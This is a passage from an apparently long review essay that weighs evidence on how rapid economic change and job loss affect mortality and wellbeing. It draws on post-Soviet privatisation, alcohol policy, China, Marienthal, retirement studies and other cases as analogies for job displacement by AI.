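Stuckler and colleagues also found that social organisations, such as churches, trade unions and sports clubs, may have offered some protection. The link between privatisation and death was weaker in countries where more people belonged to one. Each extra percentage point of membership reduced the estimated effect by about a quarter of a point. In countries where more than 45 percent of people were members, the estimated effect was only 3.4 percent and no longer statistically significant.

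This does not show that membership removed the danger. The margin of error for those countries ran from a 5.4 percent fall in mortality to a 12.3 percent rise, so an effect almost as large as the original remains possible. Membership may also be a sign of something else, such as competent local government. *Cross-Country Evidence on the Social Determinants of the Post-Socialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Irdam and King, 2018) reviewed 39 cross-country studies, in which only two of the six results on trust, belonging and voluntary work were significant. Friends and fellow members plausibly help people through a shock, but this case is only weak evidence for it.

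Two teams of economists reanalysed the data and rejected the main finding. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, concentrated on the former Soviet Union, since the original study had found no harmful link in Central and Eastern Europe. They made three changes:

1. They recoded which countries counted as mass privatisers, because the coding did not match the published definition.
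2. They allowed a delay of one or two years between privatisation and any deaths.
3. They took account of each country's long-term trend in mortality.

Any one of these changes weakened the link substantially, and any two eliminated it. When the analysis included both a two-year delay and the long-term trends, privatisation appeared to save lives. In a longer working paper, Earle and Gehlbach also compared regions within Russia and found no evidence that privatisation had raised mortality in the early 1990s.

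In *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (2010), Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski likewise found errors in the data and thought the assumptions about timing implausible. They did not offer another explanation for the deaths. In their reply, Stuckler and colleagues accused both teams of "data torture" and of making biologically implausible assumptions. They also complained that members of both teams had not declared money they had taken from organisations that supported privatisation.

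Stuckler and colleagues have a point about timing. Studies of alcohol, discussed below, show that Russian death rates could respond to a change within the same year, so a model that assumes a two-year delay may miss real deaths. The objections about coding and trends are harder to answer. The data cover only about two dozen countries, and a result that disappears after two reasonable changes to the method is a poor basis for a general claim about speed. Scheiring, Irdam and King count four of five cross-country studies as supporting a harmful effect, but such studies draw on the same few countries and so are not independent. King also co-wrote the disputed Lancet article.

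### Towns and firms

Comparing towns within one country avoids many of these problems, because all the towns had the same government, currency and inflation. In *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (2017), Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, including Stuckler, King and McKee, studied 20 towns in European Russia that each depended on a single large employer. In ten of the towns, the main firm had transferred at least 90 percent of its shares to private owners within two years. In the other ten, it had transferred less than half in any two-year period. The researchers paired towns that were similar in 1991 in size, health services, pollution, mortality, deaths from alcohol poisoning and other respects.

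Interviewers then went door to door and asked nearly 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and male partners. Of the men in the analysis, 10.6 percent in the fast towns died between 1992 and the end of 1998, compared with 9.3 percent in the slow ones. After adjustment for age, education and occupation, men in the fast towns were 17 percent more likely to die. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 13 and 21 percent. The estimate for women was similar, but too few women had died for the researchers to be confident of it.

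Two checks support the result. Death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before privatisation. They also did not differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for most of the 1990s. However, each group had only ten towns, and some estimates have margins of error that nearly include zero. The researchers also left out towns that privatised at a medium pace, so they could not check whether mortality rose steadily with the speed of privatisation.

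This is the best evidence that speed did harm, but the effect was modest. Among Russian men aged 35 to 44, the death rate rose by 74 percent in five years, and the crisis also affected men in towns that privatised slowly. Slowing privatisation might have prevented some of the deaths, but most would probably have happened anyway.

It is also unclear through what mechanism rapid privatisation would have killed people. In a 2009 column for CEPR, a European network of economists, Earle tested whether private owners sacked workers. He and two colleagues had records of nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine inherited from socialism. Firms that passed to domestic owners employed about as many people as similar firms that stayed with the state, and most of those that passed to foreign owners grew. In Russia, firms with new domestic owners became slightly less productive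 but did not cut jobs.

A Soviet firm provided more than jobs. In a one-company town, it often ran the housing, clinic, canteen, day care and holiday camps. Azarova and colleagues explain that privatised firms stopped providing these services, and that the town councils which took them over lacked the money to run them properly. A man could therefore keep his job and still lose much of what came with it. This would reconcile the town study with Earle's figures, although nobody has measured it directly.

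Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues studied 42,800 people in 52 Hungarian towns, along with official figures for 514 Russian towns. In both countries, more men died where industry lost a larger share of its jobs. Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia but had a much milder crisis, and the researchers think its social and economic policies explain the difference. That is plausible, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

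In *The Wounds of Post-Socialism*, his thesis on the Hungarian towns, Gábor Scheiring found that men's odds of dying were 12 percent higher where industry had declined severely, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Women in towns where the state kept its firms for longer had 26 percent lower odds of dying than women in towns dominated by domestic private owners. In interviews, workers described the company as the centre of their town's life and the state's involvement as a cushion. Slow privatisation appears to have mainly protected men in Russia but women in Hungary, and this odd difference is a reason not to put too much weight on either result.

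### Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol

The main rival explanation starts several years before communism fell. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against drinking. The state produced less alcohol and charged more for it, and official sales fell by as much as two-thirds. People distilled their own, but not enough to make up for the cuts. Life expectancy rose by nearly three years.

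Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign*, estimate that the campaign prevented about 400,000 deaths a year in Russia. They argue that many of the people it saved were already in poor health from drinking and died once alcohol was easy to get again. The Russian death rate had also risen steadily from 1960 to 1984. On this account, the campaign had postponed some of the deaths of the early 1990s, and others were part of a return to the older trend.

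Regional records support them. Deaths fell most during the campaign, and rose most after it, in the regions where people had drunk most before 1985. This pattern remained after the researchers allowed for local income, employment and the growth of private manufacturing.

The alcohol explanation also fits the geographic pattern of deaths better than privatisation does. Mortality surged after the anti-alcohol campaign in Belarus and the Baltic states, whether or not they reformed quickly. The surge was smaller in Central Asia, where many people are Muslim and alcohol policy mattered less. Poland and the Czech Republic, which were outside the Soviet Union, had neither the campaign nor the surge.

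Postponed deaths cannot be the whole explanation, because male life expectancy in Russia fell again a decade after the campaign ended. It had recovered to 61.3 years by 1998, then fell to 58.5 by 2002, after a financial crisis wiped out many people's savings.

Alcohol and upheaval are also hard to treat as competing explanations. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* (Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2020) uses deaths from alcohol poisoning to track how many people were drinking dangerously. These make up less than 2 percent of all deaths, so they can't change life expectancy much by themselves. But from 1984 to 2003, their yearly changes were almost perfectly inversely correlated with those in male life expectancy (−0.95), with no delay.

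Danilova and colleagues point out that state control of alcohol sales collapsed at the same time as jobs, wages, savings and public order. Brainerd and Cutler found that the price of alcohol fell by 58 percent relative to other goods between 1990 and 1994, so even people who were frightened and owed wages could afford far more vodka. Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues found that drinking rose more in Russian towns that lost more industrial jobs, however easy alcohol was to obtain, so distress probably contributed to the increase. As in Greenland, continued restrictions on alcohol might have saved many lives without slowing the rest of the transition.

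### Life satisfaction in Eastern Europe

*Lost in Transition* (Easterlin, 2009) found that life satisfaction in the post-communist countries fell with economic output in the early 1990s and rose again as output recovered, but less strongly than output did. People became more satisfied with their material standard of living but less satisfied with their work, health and family life. Life satisfaction fell most among people over 30 and those with little education. It fell about as much for women as for men, although far more men died, so mortality figures alone would understate what women suffered.

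Azarova and colleagues mention the suggestion that caring for a family gave Russian women a sense of purpose that unemployed men lacked. If so, it did not keep the women's life satisfaction from falling. A simpler reason why fewer women than men died is that women drank much less, partly because people disapproved of women who drank heavily.

Growth did not repair the damage quickly. *(Un)Happiness in Transition* (Guriev and Zhuravskaya, 2009) found that people in post-communist countries were still less satisfied than people in other countries with similar incomes, and that the gap was much larger among the old. It attributed much of the gap to worse public services, an unstable economy and the lost value of skills learned under central planning. For example, a 50-year-old engineer's experience of meeting production targets was of little use to a firm that needed to find customers.

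This comes close to the harm that writers on AI fear, since what these people knew was no longer useful. The evidence is indirect, though, because Guriev and Zhuravskaya inferred this loss from people's ages and when they were educated. Older people had also lost savings to inflation and had less time to start again.

*Happiness Convergence in Transition Countries* (2018), by Guriev and Nikita Melnikov, found that by 2016, about 25 years after the transition began, people in post-communist countries had become as satisfied as comparable people elsewhere, mostly because their own satisfaction had risen. By then, many of those who had lost most had died.

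In *Transition, Height and Well-being*, Alícia Adserà and colleagues found that people born around the start of the transition grew up about a centimetre shorter than those born somewhat earlier or later, a sign that many had been short of food or medical care as infants. But as adults they were better educated and more satisfied with their lives than their elders. People who came of age in the early 1990s had to look for their first jobs in a collapsing economy, but they had not yet spent years learning skills that were no longer needed, which may be why Easterlin found smaller losses among the under-30s.

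This cohort effect is the reverse of the one in Greenland, perhaps because young Eastern Europeans inherited a growing economy run by their own people.

### China's growth without security

China's transition is a closer comparison to benign AI than Eastern Europe's, because people in China grew richer as they lost security, while Eastern Europeans lost both income and security. *China's Life Satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012), by Easterlin, Robson Morgan and colleagues, combines several surveys from a period when consumption per person roughly quadrupled, and finds that life satisfaction did not rise to match. In the longest-running survey, it fell from about 7.3 out of 10 in 1990 to about 6.5 in 2001, then partly recovered to about 6.8 in 2007. Life satisfaction followed roughly the same course in Eastern Europe, where output had collapsed.

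In 1990 rich and poor Chinese people were almost equally satisfied with their lives. Over the next two decades, satisfaction rose in the top third of incomes and fell in the bottom third, even though most poor people could also buy more than before.

Easterlin and colleagues blame the loss of China's "iron rice bowl". Urban state firms had given workers a job for life, along with housing, medical care, child care and a pension. In the 1990s the government let state firms lay off tens of millions of workers, and much of this support disappeared with the jobs. China had introduced markets gradually since 1978, but for these workers the change was sudden.

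Hilke Brockmann and colleagues offered another explanation in *The China Puzzle* (2009). Top incomes rose so fast that most people fell further below the average even as they grew richer, and they became more dissatisfied with their finances. This resembles the effect Durkheim thought booms have on people's expectations. The timing slightly favours Easterlin's account, because satisfaction began to recover in the 2000s, when unemployment eased and the government extended health insurance and pensions, but inequality was still high. Both causes could have contributed.

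The estimated size of the fall depends heavily on the 1990 survey, which is an unreliable baseline. It covered cities better than the countryside, and it took place about a year after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests, when people may have been wary of sounding discontented. Surveys that began later cannot confirm how high satisfaction was in 1990, but they do support a low point in the early 2000s.

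Other measures of wellbeing improved. Life expectancy rose, and China had nothing like the Russian mortality crisis. Michael Phillips and colleagues (2002) estimated a suicide rate of 23 per 100,000 in the late 1990s. By 2009–2011 it was below 10, according to Chong-Wen Wang, Cecilia Chan and Paul Yip (2014). Much of the decline was among young rural women. Rapid change may have helped them, because many moved to cities, away from difficult family situations and from the pesticides that had made suicide attempts so deadly.

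For people at the bottom, though, higher consumption did not make up for losing a guaranteed job and what came with it. We cannot tell from the surveys which loss mattered most, because laid-off workers lost their wage, clinic, pension, colleagues and respected position at the same time. If the main harm was the fear of illness and old age without support, a rich society could remove that fear with public insurance, but insurance would do much less to replace colleagues or a respected position.

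### Separating speed from collapse

Russia is a poor guide to the effects of speed alone because its people also lived through hyperinflation, unpaid wages, rising crime and the end of their state. Benign AI would not cause any of these by itself. Across the post-communist countries, mortality tended to rise more where output fell more, with a correlation of −0.60 between 1989 and 1994. Scheiring, Irdam and King reviewed the cross-country studies and found that 16 of the 19 results on economic performance were significant, and nearly all of those linked a weaker economy with more deaths.

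East Germany is a better test, because its transition was among the fastest but its people kept their incomes and a functioning state. Within a year of the fall of the Berlin Wall, it had West Germany's currency, laws and welfare system. By the end of 1994, a government agency had sold or closed nearly all the state firms, and about a third of jobs had gone. Mortality among working-age men rose briefly, then fell towards the West German level. In *Money Does Matter!* (2004), Paul Frijters, John Haisken-DeNew and Michael Shields found that East Germans' life satisfaction rose over the decade after 1991, and credited more than a third of the rise to higher household incomes.

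The transition was still hard for East Germans. The number of births fell by more than half within a few years, as people put off having children or moved away, and many older workers never found another job. East Germans also had help that no other post-communist country had, because the richer West Germany paid for pensions, unemployment benefits and new hospitals. But their experience suggests that rapid change is unlikely to cause deaths on the Russian scale when incomes and public services hold up.

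The study of Russian towns is the main reason to think that pace mattered as well. All the towns went through the national collapse, but more men died in those where the main employer was privatised quickly. If the extra deaths were caused by the loss of clinics, housing and day care, the harm depended on whether anyone was ready to take over these services, and slower privatisation helped by giving councils more time. A government that funded the councils first might have privatised quickly with fewer deaths.

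## Losing work with and without losing income

China's laid-off state workers lost their incomes along with everything else their jobs had provided, but people who lose their jobs to benign AI might keep their incomes. How they would fare depends on what a job provides besides pay. An early and still influential study of that question took place in Marienthal, a factory village about 20 miles south-east of Vienna.

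### A village without work

Marienthal grew up around a textile mill, which closed in 1929. When a team of psychologists arrived more than two years later, only about one family in five had anyone in regular work. Three-quarters of families depended on unemployment relief, and the average income was about a quarter of normal wages. Many of the researchers were socialists, and Clavey (2019) traces the study to debates among Austrian Marxists about the future of the working class. Marxists generally expected such hardship to make workers rebel.

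Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel write in *Marienthal* (1933) that the researchers handed out clothes, held medical consultations, taught a course in drawing sewing patterns and took notes on the people they met. The material they collected included records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people and time sheets from 80 (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

People had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had recently added books. Between 1927 and 1931 the local Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members and the athletic club about half. The choral society lost 62 percent, partly because the factory's office staff had moved away. All these organisations had cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing, so cost cannot explain much of the decline. The few that kept or gained members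 mostly offered a financial benefit. For example, the cycling club helped with insurance, and the cremation society spared families the cost of a funeral.

The researchers also watched the main street from a hidden spot at a window and saw 46 of 68 men stop at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women. Among people they timed walking without a stop, 7 of 33 men and 10 of 17 women reached three miles an hour. Most men no longer carried a watch. On their time sheets, they filled whole hours with tasks that took a few minutes, and one man wrote for part of his morning, "In the meantime midday comes around."

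Jahoda and colleagues called the women unpaid rather than unemployed, because running their homes kept them busy all day. Nearly all of them still wanted to go back to the mill, even though they remembered doing housework late into the night after a full shift. One 29-year-old said the day she went back would be the happiest of her life, and added, "It's not only for the money." She already had plenty to do, so she was probably missing company and a life outside the house.

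There was no rebellion. The researchers judged that about 70 percent of families were resigned, meaning they looked after their homes and children but had stopped making plans. Another 23 percent still had hopes and energy, and 7 percent were in despair or apathetic. Even children wanted less, wishing for Christmas presents that cost about a third as much as those children in neighbouring villages wanted, and most of them still received less than they had hoped for.

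False reports to the authorities that villagers were working while drawing relief rose from three in 1928–29 to 21 in 1930–31. But neighbours also fed one another's children, and officials who had known the village for years thought the balance between kindness and spite had stayed about the same.

The Marienthal study has no measures of people's mood from before the closure. It also missed some of the most energetic residents, since sixty people had emigrated, most of them under 40. Its main limitation is that families lost most of their income along with their work, and the poorest families coped worst. Families that the researchers called unbroken had around 34 schillings a month for each adult, counting a child as a fraction of an adult. Families in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25. The study therefore shows the harm that losing work and income together can do, but not how much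 of it came from each.

### Jahoda's five benefits and Fryer's reply

Half a century later, Jahoda developed the findings into a general theory. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory in a review of research on people who do not work. Four employees of Google DeepMind, an AI company, wrote the review.

Jahoda argued that people take jobs for the pay but also receive five latent benefits, which they may not notice until they lose them. A job gives the day a structure, brings people into contact with others, gives them status and an identity, keeps them active, and involves them in a shared purpose. She thought losing these benefits was the main reason unemployed people became distressed. The men's empty time sheets are an obvious source for her idea of the first benefit, and the women's wish to return to the mill for the second.

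In 1986 the psychologist David Fryer argued instead that unemployment harms people mainly because they run short of money and can no longer plan or control their lives. One man in Marienthal sent out 130 job applications in his first months out of work and received no replies. Two years later he had stopped applying and was worrying about the cost of stamps. In Jahoda's theory, he needed the structure and purpose of a job, while in Fryer's he had been an active person until poverty and repeated failure left him with nothing useful to do.

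If Fryer was right, a secure income would prevent most of the harm from losing work to benign AI, provided that people could also make meaningful plans. If Jahoda was right, people would need something besides money to replace their jobs.

Each theory has some support. Chan and colleagues describe an Australian study by Creed and Macintyre (2001), in which financial strain was the strongest predictor of how unemployed people felt. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The researchers questioned people only once, so the link with financial strain may arise partly because people who are already miserable feel more strain from the same bills.

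Chan and colleagues go further and conclude that social contact is not an independent benefit of work. In European surveys, unemployed people saw their friends and family about as often as other people did. When they dropped out of clubs and outings, the main reason seemed to be lack of money. Marienthal is a partial exception, because people left its clubs even when membership cost almost nothing. Counting visits to friends may also miss the daily life among many people outside their families that the women there described.

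### Job loss in a welfare state

People who are ill or depressed are more likely to lose their jobs, which makes it hard to tell whether unemployment made them unwell. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by studying plant closures, in which healthy and unhealthy workers lose their jobs together.

Browning and Heinesen (2012) studied workers in Denmark who lost their jobs in closures. By Chan and colleagues' account, these workers were 79 percent more likely to die in the year they lost their jobs than they would otherwise have been. Twenty years later their risk was still 11 percent higher. They were more likely to die by suicide, in traffic accidents, and from alcohol-related disease and mental illness. The absolute numbers are much less dramatic, because few people of working age die in any one year. If 2 in every 1,000 workers would normally have died, a 79 percent increase would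 bring the number to between 3 and 4.

Denmark has generous unemployment benefits and public health care, so these workers lost much less than Russians did in the 1990s. Some still died as a result of losing their jobs, which is a reason to doubt that a good welfare state would make job loss harmless. However, Danish benefits do not replace a whole salary, and the study cannot rule out lost income as a cause of the deaths.

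Financial support reduces the harm of losing a job. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Having savings protected American workers but made no difference in Europe, probably because Europeans depended on savings less. In the United States, unemployment had a weaker effect on suicide in states that paid more generous benefits. But other studies have found that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income can explain.

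The effect may also outlast the unemployment. In a German study, people were still less satisfied at least five years after finding new jobs. An American study with the same methods found no lasting effect, so it is unclear how common this is.

In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Andreas Knabe and colleagues found that unemployed Germans were much less satisfied with their lives than employed Germans but had about as good a day on average. The researchers asked both groups to reconstruct the previous day and say how they had felt during each activity. The unemployed felt worse than the employed during similar activities, but they didn't spend part of the day working, which most people enjoy less than leisure. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

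### Choosing to stop

Retired people do not work either, and more than 90 percent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Wang that followed people through retirement. About 70 percent felt much the same afterwards, 25 percent felt worse and then recovered, and 5 percent steadily improved. No group became permanently worse off, although the study included only people who lived for about eight years after they retired.

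Chan and colleagues think the main reason retirees do so much better than the unemployed is that most of them chose to stop. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees say they were forced to retire, and their wellbeing declines much as it does for the unemployed. The difference remains when researchers adjust for health, income and type of job. Similarly, a study of mothers found that those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who worked for the money but would rather have been at home.

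Choice probably matters, but these comparisons likely exaggerate its effect. A person who retires because of a bad back or a sick husband has troubles that statistical adjustment only partly accounts for. People who choose to retire are also those who expect to enjoy it, so their contentment is a poor guide to how colleagues who kept working would feel without work.

Many people could lose work without choosing to, which matters if Chan and colleagues are even partly right about the importance of choice. TIME (2026) reported a global survey in which 40 percent of respondents expected their jobs to be automated within ten years, but only 21 percent thought this should happen.

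Retirement also has harmful effects that life satisfaction scores do not reflect. Studies that use differences between countries' pension rules have found that retiring early impairs memory and other mental abilities. On average, retirees lose a little of their sense of purpose, though people who leave physically hard jobs in which they had little say often gain some.

The people who were most successful at work may have the most to lose. *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early* (Hills, 2026) mentions a Swedish study in which retirees had more depressive symptoms if their self-esteem had depended on doing well at work, and a Chinese study in which former heads of state work units were more depressed than other retirees. Hills, a former president of The Washington Post, is writing commentary rather than reviewing the research, but the contact argument predicts this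 pattern.

Older people can replace some of what they lose. In the studies that Chan and colleagues review, retirees who volunteered were healthier and more satisfied, and had a stronger sense of purpose. One hour a week was enough to see a difference, and more than two hours added little. Some of this is surely because healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer. But if even part of the effect is real, people may need much less organised activity than a full-time job provides.

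### Retiring from unemployment

People who go straight from unemployment to retirement provide an unusually clean test of how being classed as unemployed affects wellbeing. When an unemployed man of 64 reaches pension age, his income and daily routine may hardly change, but he now counts as retired.

In a German study by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), people who made this transition became significantly more satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues also cite a wider European study, in which depression among the unemployed fell by 23 percent when they passed their country's early retirement age. Government payments and social activities did not increase significantly.

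Neither Jahoda's theory nor Fryer's fully explains this. The new pensioners had no more structure, activity, company or money than before. They did gain a respectable status, one of Jahoda's five benefits, without working. The simplest explanation is that much of the unhappiness of unemployment comes from failing to do what society expects of a healthy adult.

Another explanation, which Fryer could offer, is that pensioners can plan ahead more easily than unemployed people with the same current income. A pension is usually more secure than unemployment benefit, and pensioners don't have to keep applying for jobs and being turned down. The studies don't clearly separate the effect of less shame from the effect of less uncertainty, and people replaced by AI could benefit from both.

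Other evidence also suggests that social expectations matter. A meta-analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment did more harm in countries with a stronger norm that people should work. In Britain, unemployed people were less unhappy if their partner, the other adults in their household or many people of their sex in the region were also out of work, even though high local unemployment makes it harder to find a job.

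If nearly everyone stopped working at the same time, being out of work would no longer mark anyone as a failure, and some of the distress that researchers measure among the unemployed might disappear. A slow or uneven transition could be worse in this respect, because those who lost their jobs first would still live among people who expected them to work. People who kept their jobs might suffer too, since some studies find that workers become less happy when unemployment around them rises.

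Unemployment may be less shameful when it is common, but it is not necessarily less dangerous. In Marienthal, four-fifths of families had no regular earner, yet the men still lost track of their days and the villagers stopped making plans. This may have been because they were poor, or because people elsewhere in Austria were still working. Browning and Heinesen also found that in Denmark, the increase in deaths was larger where local unemployment was high.

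How quickly expectations would change is also uncertain. Many people see retirement as a reward for decades of work, but neither a 25-year-old who had never had a job nor their neighbours could see a guaranteed income that way.

### Lottery winners and a salary for leaving

Most lottery winners keep working, though they could stop. In American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85 to 89 percent of winners kept working. The average prize was nearly $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones, where the winners who kept working had still won $5.2 million on average. People whose identity depended heavily on work were more likely to stay. Many of the Swedish winners worked shorter hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave.

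This is good evidence that many people want more from a job than money. However, the smaller prizes would not support a young person for life, and winners who kept their jobs had both the prize and a salary. They also stayed in a society where most adults work. Their choices are weak evidence of how they would feel if there were no jobs to keep.

For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, in collaboration with the research organisation More in Common and with support from Google DeepMind. Jacobs asked workers whether they would leave their jobs in return for a guaranteed income. A majority said they would leave if the income matched their current salary, but one-fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of it.

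Of the respondents, 81 percent were satisfied with their jobs, so most of the people who would leave do not seem to hate theirs. Jacobs classified about a third of workers as valuing their job for its own sake, nearly a quarter as driven by its social side, 17 percent as driven by status, and just over a quarter as working mainly for the money. These motives were spread evenly across income groups and between office and manual workers, so losing meaningful work would not be a problem for professionals alone.

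The survey and the lottery studies measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A lottery winner who keeps working gives up some free time for more income, whereas a worker who turns down Jacobs's offer gives up the same free time for no extra income. The survey therefore comes closer to measuring how much people value work apart from pay. It suggests that most would exchange their present job for free time at the same income, though some might then look for different work. Answers to a hypothetical question are also unreliable, because few people have lived for years without a job.

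People sound more attached to work when they talk about society in general. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a poll in which 67 percent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Respondents preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income. Perhaps some people believe that others need work more than they themselves do.

A policy that suited the majority in Jacobs's survey would fail the one-fifth who would refuse to stop working even if they were paid more than they earn now. They would lose something they value more than the money, and a guaranteed income would not compensate them.

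### State jobs in the Gulf

The Arab states of the Persian Gulf used their oil money to employ their citizens. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 percent. Foreigners did most of the work in private firms. A world with benign AI could resemble these rich economies, which run largely on other people's labour and give their own citizens comfortable jobs.

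Chan and colleagues report that public-sector employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied than private-sector employees. Public jobs have been so attractive that many young people in the Gulf stayed unemployed while they waited for one. But these jobs also paid better, were more secure and involved less work, so the comparison does not show that state jobs provide meaning, or whether the same people would have been just as happy with the salary and no job.

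The arrangement left citizens dependent on the state. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, governments tried to move people into private firms, but many would not accept the lower wages and some lacked the skills. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities, and often repressed people who objected. Chan and colleagues compare this with marriages in which one partner relies on the other's earnings. After a divorce late in life, American women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average and men's by 21 percent.

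The Eastern Cherokee also received money they did not have to earn, but they governed the casino that produced it. Gulf citizens had little say over the oil revenue or the governments that distributed it. If a few companies or a state controlled most of the income from AI, everyone else could be in a position like that of the Gulf citizens, even if the payments were generous at first.

### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

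Jahoda returned to Marienthal in late 1933, after an authoritarian government had set up a work scheme for the unemployed. In an introduction to Jahoda and colleagues' book, the sociologist Christian Fleck reports that she opposed almost everything the government did but supported this scheme, because she thought only work could overcome the villagers' resignation.

The public employment service tested a similar idea in Marienthal, which is now part of Gramatneusiedl, a municipality with a labour force of about 4,000. From October 2020 to March 2024, the service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who had helped to design the programme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

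Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling. They could then take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or work for a new social enterprise, where the work included renovating furniture, tending public gardens and helping elderly residents. Staff fitted the jobs to people's health, skills and available hours. The pay was the legal minimum for each occupation, around €1,500 a month in 2020. Nobody had to accept a job, but everyone who was offered one after the training took it.

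Kasy and Lehner made three comparisons:

1. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education, health and similar factors. In each pair, they chose one person at random to start work in December 2020, while the other waited until April 2021. They surveyed both groups in February, when only the first was working.
2. They compared the municipality with a weighted average of similar towns, to see whether the programme had destroyed other jobs.
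3. They compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three of those towns, who would never receive a guaranteed job.

The random comparison tests each of Jahoda's five benefits. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Measure | Score of those still waiting | Gain among those at work | Probability of a gain this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
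| Freedom from financial strain | 44.2 | 19.9 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 61.5 | 13.8 | 2.9% |
| Regular activity | 55.5 | 11.1 | 5.7% |
| Social contact | 56.9 | 8.5 | 12.3% |
| Shared purpose | 55.3 | 6.3 | 15.7% |
| Time structure | 67.0 | 5.0 | 17.3% |

The jobs relieved financial strain most, as Fryer would have expected. Of Jahoda's five benefits, recognition by other people improved most clearly, which fits the studies of people who retire from unemployment. Time structure, the subject of the original study's most famous observations, improved least. All five improved, as Jahoda predicted, but only 43 people answered these questions, so the differences between the benefits could easily be due to chance.

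People with jobs also scored about 15 points higher on a general measure of wellbeing. Anxiety and depression improved only slightly, and chance could explain the change. A year later, participants still felt more recognised, more secure and better off than unemployed people in the other towns. Only about a third of the people approached in those towns answered the survey, which weakens this comparison.

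People still waiting for their jobs rated their social status higher than unemployed people elsewhere did, and were more likely to feel that their lives had improved. Perhaps the promise of work let them plan ahead, or perhaps they no longer thought of themselves as unemployed.

The programme nearly eliminated long-term unemployment in the municipality, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that it displaced other jobs. It cost 28 percent more per person than the usual mix of benefits and training. Most of the extra employment was in subsidised jobs, which means few people moved on to jobs that would have existed without the programme.

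The trial shows that a paid job can help people who have been unemployed for a long time, but their average income also rose from €888 to €1,280 a month, so it's unclear whether they needed the work itself. In the largest American trial of unconditional cash, adults gained little lasting benefit. That makes it less likely that money alone explains the gains in Austria, though the two trials differed in their participants and measures.

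In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), which Kasy and Lehner cite, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They paid one group to work and gave another the same money without work. Those who worked ended up with much better psychological wellbeing than those who received only the money, and two-thirds of the workers said they would go on working for a while without pay. This is stronger evidence for Jahoda's side than anything from Marienthal, because the two groups had the same income.

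People in a refugee camp have few other ways to spend their time or earn respect, so work may matter more there than it would in a rich country. Jobs were also scarce for the participants in both experiments. A guaranteed job might bring less recognition if everyone had one or knew that a machine could do it better.

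## Changes people adopted by choice: Manus, the Amish and television in Fiji

Few people in the earlier cases chose the change that harmed them. Nobody consulted the weavers of Marienthal before the mill closed, and Danes directed most of Greenland's modernization. People in these cases may have suffered because the change was fast or because they had no say in it. The Manus people of the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea, help separate these causes because they changed very quickly but largely on their own initiative. The Amish of North America decide together which new technologies to accept. Television in Fiji and Facebook at American colleges spread through the choices of individual households and students.

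### Peri in 1928 and 1953

The American anthropologist Margaret Mead lived in the Manus village of Peri in 1928, and described how it later changed in *New Lives for Old* (1956). When she first lived there, the houses stood on posts in a lagoon, and people visited one another by canoe. They believed that the ghosts of dead relatives caused illness to punish bad behaviour, including failure to repay debts. Many debts came from marriage, because the families of the bride and groom had to exchange large quantities of goods. A young man needed older relatives to pay his share, and then worked for years to repay them. Some young men went away to earn wages, but senior men took their earnings when they came home, according to Knight's (2022) summary of Mead's book.

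When Mead returned in 1953, the villagers had moved to rows of houses on the shore. They wore European clothes, had publicly rejected the marriage exchanges, and settled village business by a show of hands. Mead thought they had remade their society within a generation and were doing well. She saw their experience as support for what she considered an American belief, that people can change quickly and happily, "without violence, without madness, without coercion, and of their own free will". The essayist Roger Sandall, who reprints the passage, admires Mead's outlook but thinks she was probably too optimistic.

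### The American base and the New Way

Much of the push for change came from the Second World War. American forces drove the Japanese out of the islands in 1944 and built a base with housing for 150,000 troops, according to *Like Fire* (Schwartz and Smith, 2021). Theodore Schwartz first went to Manus in 1953 as Mead's assistant and kept returning until 1995.

The Americans paid well by local standards, gave away food and clothing, and seemed friendlier than the Australians who governed the islands. Black soldiers served in segregated construction units and did most of the manual labour, but many islanders were impressed that Black men had mastered the machines. In 1954 a canoe crewman proudly showed Schwartz a bridge that Black soldiers had built. Many islanders took the Americans' overwhelming display of ability as evidence that they could live the same way, whereas the HackerNoon essay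 would predict that it destroyed their confidence.

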